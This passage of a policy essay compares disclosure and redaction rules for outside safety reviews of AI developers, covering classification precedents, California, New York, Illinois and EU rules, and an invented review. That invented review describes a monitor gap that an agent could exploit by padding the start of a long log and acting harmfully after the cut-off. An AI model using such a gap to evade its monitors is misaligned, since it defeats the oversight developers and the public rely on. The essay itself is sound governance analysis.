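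The rule is hard to enforce because it concerns purpose. A document may be both embarrassing and sensitive, and an official who wants to hide a mistake can usually find a security reason to give. The best-known American case began in 1948, when a B-29 bomber testing secret equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. The widows of three civilians sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would endanger national security, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report.

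The daughter of one of the dead men obtained a declassified copy in 2000. It described an engine fire and the Air Force's failure to fit heat shields required by its own orders, but it revealed little about the equipment. The families went back to court, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005 to reopen the case, partly because details of the aircraft could have been sensitive in the early 1950s. They may have been, but nobody outside the Air Force had checked at the time, and the families did not learn about the heat shields for half a century.

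### How much the government classifies without need

A commission on government secrecy under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported in 1997 that the government had made almost 400,000 new Top Secret designations in 1995, mostly by applying earlier decisions to new documents. It also quoted Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, who thought only about a tenth of classification protected real secrets.

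Later officials gave lower but still high figures. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a congressional subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information did not need to be classified. Kean, who had just read a great deal of it as chairman of the 9/11 Commission, put the share at three-quarters. In 2022 the director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, wrote to two senators that the classification system's failings harmed national security by keeping agencies from sharing information in time.

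These are impressions, and each official had read a different part of the files. A 2006 audit by the Information Security Oversight Office is firmer evidence. Agencies had removed more than 25,000 records from the open shelves of the National Archives because they thought the records should still be secret. The office checked a sample of 1,353 and found that 24 per cent clearly did not qualify for secrecy and another 12 per cent were questionable.

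Officials overclassify partly because they can get into serious trouble for releasing a secret but almost never for keeping a harmless one. In 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and its lawyer, Erwin Griswold, told the Supreme Court that publication would do grave harm. In 1989, Griswold wrote in *The Washington Post* that he had never seen any trace of such harm, and that officials who classify documents worry mainly about embarrassment.

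An AI company's lawyers have similar incentives when they mark up a reviewer's draft. They risk blame for a leaked trade secret, but readers can't complain about the removal of a harmless paragraph they never saw.

### A panel that can overrule the agencies

President Clinton created the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel in 1995, and it began work the next year. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the office of the director of national intelligence and the National Security Council staff. The CIA joins when its information is involved. Anyone who has asked an agency to declassify a document and lost the agency's internal appeal can ask the panel to review the decision. The panel decides by majority vote, and the agency must comply unless its head persuades the president to intervene.

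In its first fifteen years or so, the panel released more text from about two of every three documents it ruled on. The officials on the panel had read the full text and worked for agencies with secrets of their own, yet they often disagreed with the agency that wanted to withhold it. The two-thirds figure can't be applied to all secrets, because people appeal against the decisions they think weakest.

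However, the panel rules on only a few hundred documents in a productive year, whereas agencies reported about 95 million classification decisions in 2012, many of them for routine emails. Appeals can also wait years, which is too long for most findings about an AI model.

### What the law requires of AI developers

Three American states and the European Union now have rules on what large AI developers must publish. Most of the duties in all three state laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

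California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish its framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new model. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

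Embarrassment is not on the list, so California has in effect adopted part of the intelligence rule. But the law does not entitle anyone to read the original. The attorney general could probably demand it in a lawsuit, but only after finding reason to suspect the cuts. In a law-review note, Martinez points out that developers that have signed confidentiality agreements with other companies may break those agreements if they redact too little and face state penalties if they redact too much.

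The California law contains little about reviewers. A developer has to summarise the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it could do so in a sentence without mentioning what they found. Late amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

New York's RAISE Act lost similar provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described a version that required a yearly independent audit and unredacted copies for two state bodies. Neither requirement appears in the replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 27 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE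 Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The wording of the act's redaction rule is almost identical to California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may add further publication requirements, so New York could fill some of the gaps without another law. Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits* describes a bill to restore the audits. The bill was still in a Senate committee in mid-2026.

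Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must be able to read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises without taking notes. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

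Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and the report itself, with "appropriate redactions". The grounds for redaction and the duty to explain it are the same as in California. State officials do not automatically see more than the public, because the developer sends them the redacted copy and they can request access to the report only "with redactions". Yet the act exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters must have thought that officials might sometimes obtain one.

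The Illinois audit covers compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the redaction rule. An auditor who has read the originals could therefore report that a developer removed passages from its safety framework unnecessarily. That would be the first routine outside check on redactions under any of the three state laws. But the developer also redacts the audit report, and the act gives the auditor no right to tell the public whether those cuts matter, though the next year's auditor might notice them.

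The maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The smallest company that the law treats as large has $500 million in annual revenue, so its first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of that.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

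Under the code's safety chapter, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office its full report on a model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The developer may remove material from the summary to protect its safeguards or sensitive commercial information, and the code does not require it to explain each removal. The developer must normally use independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as when the model is no riskier than one already assessed. It should also give the AI Office any reports these evaluators have written, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings.

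| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who is entitled to the unredacted text | Must the developer explain redactions to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Nobody outside the company | Yes, as far as secrecy allows |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Nobody outside the company | Yes, as far as secrecy allows |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | The auditor | Yes, as far as secrecy allows |
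| EU code, safety chapter | Voluntary; the Commission can enforce the act behind it | The AI Office | No |

Under the European rules, an official gets the full text, but the public learns less about the cuts. The American states require a public explanation of the cuts, but almost nobody can check it. If a developer follows both sets of rules, a regulator in Brussels can read its full report, and readers in California know what kind of material is missing. A single law with both requirements would be better than either set of rules.

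Federal law may override the state rules. In June 2026 two members of the House published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also override them, but would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The redaction rules could survive in federal law, since one federal draft's provisions on frontier models closely follow the state laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

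### Four possible deciders

Under most current arrangements, the developer decides what to remove from a report. In the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for instance, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms, according to Charnock and colleagues. The developer could share or hand over that decision in three ways.

| Who decides | What they know best | What they gain from silence |
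|---|---|---|
| The developer | Which details are secret and what a rival could do with them | Protection from competitors, lawsuits and criticism |
| The reviewer | Which details the conclusions depend on | The developer's goodwill and future access |
| A regulator | What other companies already know | Less risk of blame for a leak, and cover for its own mistakes |
| An independent panel | Little at first, though it can hear both sides | Less risk of blame for a leak |

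The developer's knowledge is hard to replace. For example, a reviewer may not realise that a competitor could work out the company's training method from an ordinary-looking number. But the developer also has the most to gain from removing material, and few companies have anyone on staff independent enough to resist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored zero for the role of internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. The scores cover only written policies, so a company may do better in practice.

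A reviewer is the best judge of whether a passage matters to the argument, but its need for the developer's goodwill is a weakness. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators may also soften findings if they hope to be hired by the company. They suggest rotating reviewers and making them wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed, as bank examiners must. Reviewers also gain influence and reputation from what they publish, so they may underrate the danger of a detail that makes their report more persuasive.

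Only a regulator that reads several companies' reports can check whether a company's rivals already know a method it wants to keep secret. If three developers have each told the regulator in confidence about the same method, it is no longer much of a secret among them. The regulator can then reject a claim that publishing the method would help competitors, without revealing who knows what. It would still have to consider companies that haven't reported the method, including foreign ones. Regulators also have their own secrets to protect, such as a warning they received and ignored. Their willingness to publish can also change with the government, as the American testing center's silence in 2026 suggests.

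An independent panel would have the least reason to protect either side, but it would also start out knowing the least, and its members would share the official's fear of approving the one release that goes wrong. The American appeals panel has overcome that fear fairly often, perhaps because its members decide together and come from agencies with different secrets. An AI version might include a security specialist, a scientist from outside the industry and a former judge. They would need clearance to read the disputed passages, funding independent of the company in the dispute, and a deadline of weeks rather than years.

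These roles work better together. The developer could propose each cut and give a reason for it. The reviewer could cover the cut in its redaction statement, and challenge it if the reason looks false. The panel would then see only the disputes. There might be few of them, because a company that expects an outsider to read its reasons will probably drop its weakest claims, as the chemical companies did.

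The arrangement also needs a rule for disputes that the panel does not settle by the deadline, and it should depend on why the developer wants the passage removed. If the developer says that the passage would help someone defeat a safeguard, it should be withheld until the panel decides, because a wrong release could do serious harm. If the developer claims only a trade secret, the passage should be published at the deadline. This would give developers a reason to describe their trade secrets as dangers, so the panel should hear claims of danger first and publish how many it rejects from each company.

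## Four sets of disclosure rules applied to one review

A veto or an exit clause can keep far more of a review from readers than redaction can, and a long delay can make a finding useless by the time it appears. No two real reviews have produced the same findings under different disclosure rules, so the simplest way to compare the rules is to apply them to an invented review.

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model internally as a research assistant. In its safety plan, the developer rates the risk of the model sabotaging this research as very low. Two reviewers from a nonprofit spend six weeks in the developer's offices and give its staff a report with five findings. The company, reviewers and findings are invented, though some of the findings resemble things METR has reported.

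- A flaw in the main argument. The developer relies on monitors that caught 95 per cent of test attacks, but an older and weaker model wrote those attacks. Nobody knows how many of the new model's attacks the monitors would catch.
- An exploitable weakness. The monitors read only the first part of a very long activity log. An agent could fill the start with harmless work and do something harmful after the cut-off.
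- A figure that reveals a training method. The developer spent 40 per cent of the model's training compute on practice tasks that its previous model had written. Competitors do not know that this works.
- An embarrassing lapse. Staff put the model to work before running a test that the company's own rules required. They ran it eleven days later, and the model passed.
- A dissent. One reviewer accepts "very low" because the model still makes too many mistakes to carry out a long plot. The other thinks the training figure shows that the model is improving too fast for this to be reassuring, and would call the risk unknown.

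The developer's staff receive all of this on day 0 under each set of rules. The comparison also assumes that the company uses every right it has to protect itself, short of lying. Many companies would be less defensive. Anthropic, for example, could have blocked METR's review of October 2026 but removed nothing from it.

### What outsiders would learn

Under a developer veto, the reviewers need written approval before they publish anything, as testers did in OpenAI's 2025 contracts. The developer offers to approve a one-page summary in which the reviewers "broadly agree" with the plan and suggest harder tests for the monitors. This summary would barely reflect the dissenting reviewer's opinion. If the reviewers refuse, they can't publish anything, and the safety plan stays on the developer's website with no criticism beside it.

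A silent exit leaves the wording to the reviewers but lets the developer withdraw after reading their private report. METR gave four companies this option in 2026. In this case, the developer reads about the skipped test and leaves on day 20. It could have accepted the criticism of its argument, but withdrawing over one embarrassing finding keeps the whole report from being published. The reviewers may expect this and leave out the skipped test to keep the company in. That might be sensible once, but the developer would learn that threatening to leave works.

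Under the rules for publication with narrow removals, the developer has 30 days to correct factual errors and remove material on a few agreed grounds, including security and trade secrets. It removes the description of the cut-off and the training figure. The rest of the review appears with a redaction statement.

Because of the dissent, each reviewer has to make a separate statement about the removals. The missing figure matters a great deal to the dissenter's conclusion and hardly at all to the other reviewer's, so a joint assurance that the conclusions do not depend on the removals would be true of only one. Even with separate statements, readers know that the dissenter relied on a number but cannot judge whether it supports her.

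For the staged release, suppose a government institute receives the complete report in confidence on day 0. On day 7 the reviewers announce that they have reported a serious weakness and will describe it by day 90. On day 14 they publish the criticism, the skipped test and the dissent. The developer claims that the training figure would help its rivals, and the reviewers appeal to a panel like the one that can overrule American agencies. On day 45 the panel lets the developer give a range, "between a third and a half", and schedules the exact figure for release one year after the review.

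| | Developer veto | Silent exit | Narrow removals | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public learns of the review | Day 60, if the reviewers accept the summary | Never | Day 30 | Day 7 |
| Flaw in the argument | Day 60, as a suggestion | Never | Day 30 | Day 14 |
| Exploitable weakness | Never | Never | Day 30, without details | Day 7 without details, by day 90 with them |
| Training figure | Never | Never | Day 30, only that it is missing | Day 45 as a range, exact after a year |
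| Skipped test | Never | Never | Day 30 | Day 14 |
| Dissent | Never | Never | Day 30, without the figure behind it | Day 14, with the range added on day 45 |
| Government reader | Sees what the public sees | Sees nothing | Sees what the public sees | Sees everything on day 0 |

Sending the report to government officials is useful only if they act on it. They could ask other developers whether their monitors also stop reading long logs, without naming the company that prompted the question. If they do nothing, the publication dates stay the same, because the reviewers publish the report themselves.

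Under the terms that Transluce accepted from OpenAI, the reviewers could not have published any results about this model because it is internal-only. Editorial control would not have changed that, even if the developer had wanted no redactions.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, sets out three reporting tiers in its *Issue Brief* on tests of biological risk. Main findings and limitations go to the public, detailed analysis goes to trusted networks, and specific vulnerabilities and training data stay private. These tiers work well for the cut-off in the logs but help little with the skipped test. They rank information by how much harm it could do, and the skipped test is safe to publish but unwelcome to the company.

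### How much access publication can afford to lose

The table favours publication partly because the developer admitted the reviewers under all four sets of rules. In reality it might have refused some of them. A flaw gets fixed only if the developer admits reviewers, the reviewers find the flaw and report it plainly, and the developer then corrects it. The chance of a fix is therefore the product of four chances:

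access × finding × reporting × correction

Suppose secrecy gives a 0.9 chance of access and a 0.4 chance of correction. Suppose also that publication raises the chance of correction to 0.7, because outsiders can see whether the developer acts, and leaves the chances of finding and reporting unchanged. The product of access and correction under secrecy is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so publication does better as long as the chance of access stays above 0.36 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.51.

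The inputs are all unmeasured guesses. With a 0.6 chance of finding the flaw and a 0.9 chance of reporting it, about 19 per cent of flaws would be fixed under secrecy and about 26 per cent under publication with access of 0.7, so most would remain either way.

The right value for correction probably depends on the finding. A developer has its own reasons to fix a monitor that its agents could evade, and Anthropic fixed one such bug within 24 hours of METR reporting it. If secrecy gives a 0.6 chance of correction for flaws like that, publication does better only if access is above about 0.77. Managers have much less reason to rewrite an argument whose conclusion they like, so 0.4 may be too high for flaws in the argument. This is a reason to publish criticism of the argument early and the exploitable details late.

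Reporting may also change. If reviewers soften their text because the company will see it published, publication has to come with more access to make up for it. In the next table, reporting under secrecy stays at 0.9.

| Chance of plain reporting under publication | Access that publication needs |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |

If the chance of plain reporting under publication is below about 0.46, publication does worse than secrecy even if every developer grants access. But publication could instead make plain reporting more likely, since a reviewer who expects other scientists to read the report has a reason to be thorough, and one who writes only for the company still wants its goodwill. If the chance of plain reporting is 0.8 under secrecy and 0.9 under publication, the access rate publication needs to match secrecy falls to about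 0.46.

The silent exit does better in this model than in the table. Suppose it keeps access at 0.9, and the developer corrects 0.7 of the flaws after staying and 0.4 after leaving. The silent exit then leads to more repairs than ordinary publication with access of 0.7, as long as developers leave fewer than about half of the reviews that find a flaw. METR's concession to the four companies may have been a good trade by this measure. But the measure counts only repairs, and the public learns nothing from the reviews that developers abandon.

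The model omits other benefits and costs. A published finding can warn rival companies and inform legislators even if the developer ignores it, but it can also help an attacker before the flaw is fixed. In the model, a flaw fixed after two years also counts the same as one fixed in two days.

The most serious omission is that the developers with the worst flaws may also be the most likely to refuse review. Suppose half of developers are careful and accept public reviews with probability 0.9, while the careless half accept with probability 0.3. Average access is then 0.6, above the 0.51 that publication needs. But if the careless half have four-fifths of the flaws, the chance that reviewers get access to the developer with a given flaw falls to 0.42, and publication does worse. Careless developers may also be the worst at correcting flaws in private, which would favor publication. The indirect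 evidence on access is too thin to show which effect is larger.

A developer can also restrict whom reviewers talk to and what they read. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that in the November pilots, if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four outside organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that reviewers can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

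In the invented review, the engineer who remembers the skipped test might well be missing from such a list. In the model, that developer would still count as having granted access, and the engineer's absence would appear as a lower chance of finding the flaw. Transluce's partial remedy is to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

### Where the proposals agree

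On 18 September 2026 Anthropic wrote that there were no standards for what embedded reviewers should see or how they should report. The AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions the same day, and by the end of the month Apollo Research had published its principles and Charnock and colleagues their paper. Brundage and colleagues had already set out a scheme for audits in January. OpenAI still told NPR in November that no standards existed for embedded evaluations. Both companies were right in the sense that no developer has to follow any of these proposals.

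Under all the proposals, outsiders would examine a company's internal practices as well as its finished models, and the public would learn something about the result. None would let the developer control the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues and the Forum's signatories want the reviewer to have editorial control, while Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors but not unduly influence the verdict. In every case, some information would have to stay out of the public version.

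This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent endorsements would be. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper helped write both papers and signed the Forum's letter. Two Apollo researchers were among the January paper's many co-authors. The proposals come from a small community of people who mostly do reviews or study them, and a developer's lawyers would start from different assumptions.

Even so, some of the shared terms appear in contracts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that lets its team of six publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will describe its terms using AEF-1, a standard from the Forum. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes and periods of responsible disclosure.

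### What each proposal leaves exposed

Of the invented findings, the training figure is the hardest case for the Forum's conditions. Its signatories would allow removals only to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a "time-limited redaction process". That wording limits how long the developer may spend asking for removals, but not how long a removed passage stays secret. The figure is plainly intellectual property, so the developer could keep it secret permanently, and the letter does not require reviewers to state whether it mattered. The public would hear about the dissent, because the signatories want reviewers to share how their conclusions differ, but could not weigh it without the evidence.

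Charnock and colleagues handle this better by having reviewers say whether each removal is material to the conclusions. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, which matches the default schedule for the confidential summaries California already requires. Each report would list the recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would publish a response with a plan, a timetable and its reasons for declining any advice. If the monitors in the invented review still stopped reading long logs three months later, the public would know that a serious recommendation was outstanding.

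This would probably raise the chance of correction more than any of the other proposals. It would also do the most to make developers reluctant to take part, as the paper concedes. One compromise it discusses is an exit clause milder than METR's, under which the developer could block the findings but not the fact, purpose and dates of the review. In the invented case, outsiders would know that reviewers had spent six weeks on the monitoring of an internal model and had published no findings. Some would guess why, and others might take the review as a sign of approval. Charnock and colleagues see the appeal of such a clause but do not recommend it, and they want guarantees that developers cannot block publication.

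Apollo Research starts from the developer's own safety claims, which reviewers try to verify or falsify. This works well for the flaw in the main argument, because asking who wrote the test attacks is enough to refute the claim about the monitors. It works less well for the skipped test. In the OpenAI pilot, the four claims concern whether training encouraged the model to subvert its developer, whether tests could provoke it to, whether it had tried during internal use, and whether anyone would notice its reasoning. All four claims could be true even if the company had broken its own testing rules. The approach therefore doesn't protect the public's interest in problems that no claim covers, unless the reviewers can add claims of their own.

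Apollo describes its principles as a minimal starting point and warns that embedded reviews may achieve little if reviewers lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Those dangers correspond closely to the chances of access, finding and correction in the model.

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check a company against its own policies as well as its claims, so an audit would cover the skipped test. Their rules are weaker on publication, because the public version may be only a summary. A summary can omit a dissent without containing a false sentence, as the 2002 white paper on Iraq nearly did.

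They propose checking the auditors instead of showing everyone the evidence. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Each audit would also carry one of four assurance levels, from the best current practice to a level at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Checking the auditors is a reasonable substitute for public evidence in an industry with mature auditors, such as accounting. AI has very few auditors and nobody with authority over them, so for now readers would have to trust the summary.

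Most of the proposals also try to protect reviewers so that they can report plainly. The Forum's signatories want protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues even if a reviewer's conclusions are unflattering. Charnock and colleagues want a contractual "safe harbour", a promise not to sue reviewers for honest work within the agreed scope. Funding is the harder problem, and Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in embedded evaluation, and a reviewer with that much invested in a partnership has a strong reason not to offend the other partner.

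### Taking a finding to the board or the government

Suppose the developer's managers read about the cut-off in the logs and decide not to fix it. METR's public account of its March 2026 attack on Anthropic's monitors included no formal procedure for that situation. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but reviewers cannot count on every developer to do so.

Charnock and colleagues propose that findings go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns then go to the board or another oversight body. They acknowledge that the first step may fail, since one employee may lack the authority to impose an expensive repair or may prefer to play the finding down. They don't specify how serious a concern must be to be escalated. Reviewers may also not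 discover between visits that a flaw remains, which is one reason the paper favours continuous reviews.

The Forum's signatories would give reviewers prompt and unfiltered contact with the board at any time, and Brundage and colleagues would routinely send it the full report. Routine delivery lets reviewers inform the board without accusing managers of failing, as they would have to do when escalating a concern. This matters because those managers decide whether to invite the reviewers back. But directors may not read a long technical report any more carefully than most senators read the estimate on Iraq, so the reviewer should attach a single page listing what remains unfixed.

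Transluce's agreement with OpenAI combines the two approaches, since the Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings in any case and can also hear disputes.

Escalation to a government is more contentious. Charnock and colleagues would reserve it for exceptional cases, though they rank it among the high-priority additions developers could make to the main recommendations. The contract would name the official body, set the threshold for contacting it, and list anything the reviewer still had to leave out. For the invented review, the threshold might be a monitoring gap still open after 90 days.

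They expect some developers to refuse reviews that could lead to such a report. By the model's rough estimate, if the threat of official attention raised the chance of correction from 0.7 to 0.8, it would be worthwhile as long as it reduced access by less than an eighth. A government body that cannot order a repair would probably not achieve even that increase, and few of the bodies that now read AI findings can order one.

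A company cannot respond to a tougher reporting rule by turning reviewers away if the law requires it to admit them. Illinois will require large developers to admit compliance auditors from 2028. Legislators who want officials to hear about unrepaired weaknesses could attach the reporting duty to audits of that kind without reducing access, and let voluntary reviews report to the board.
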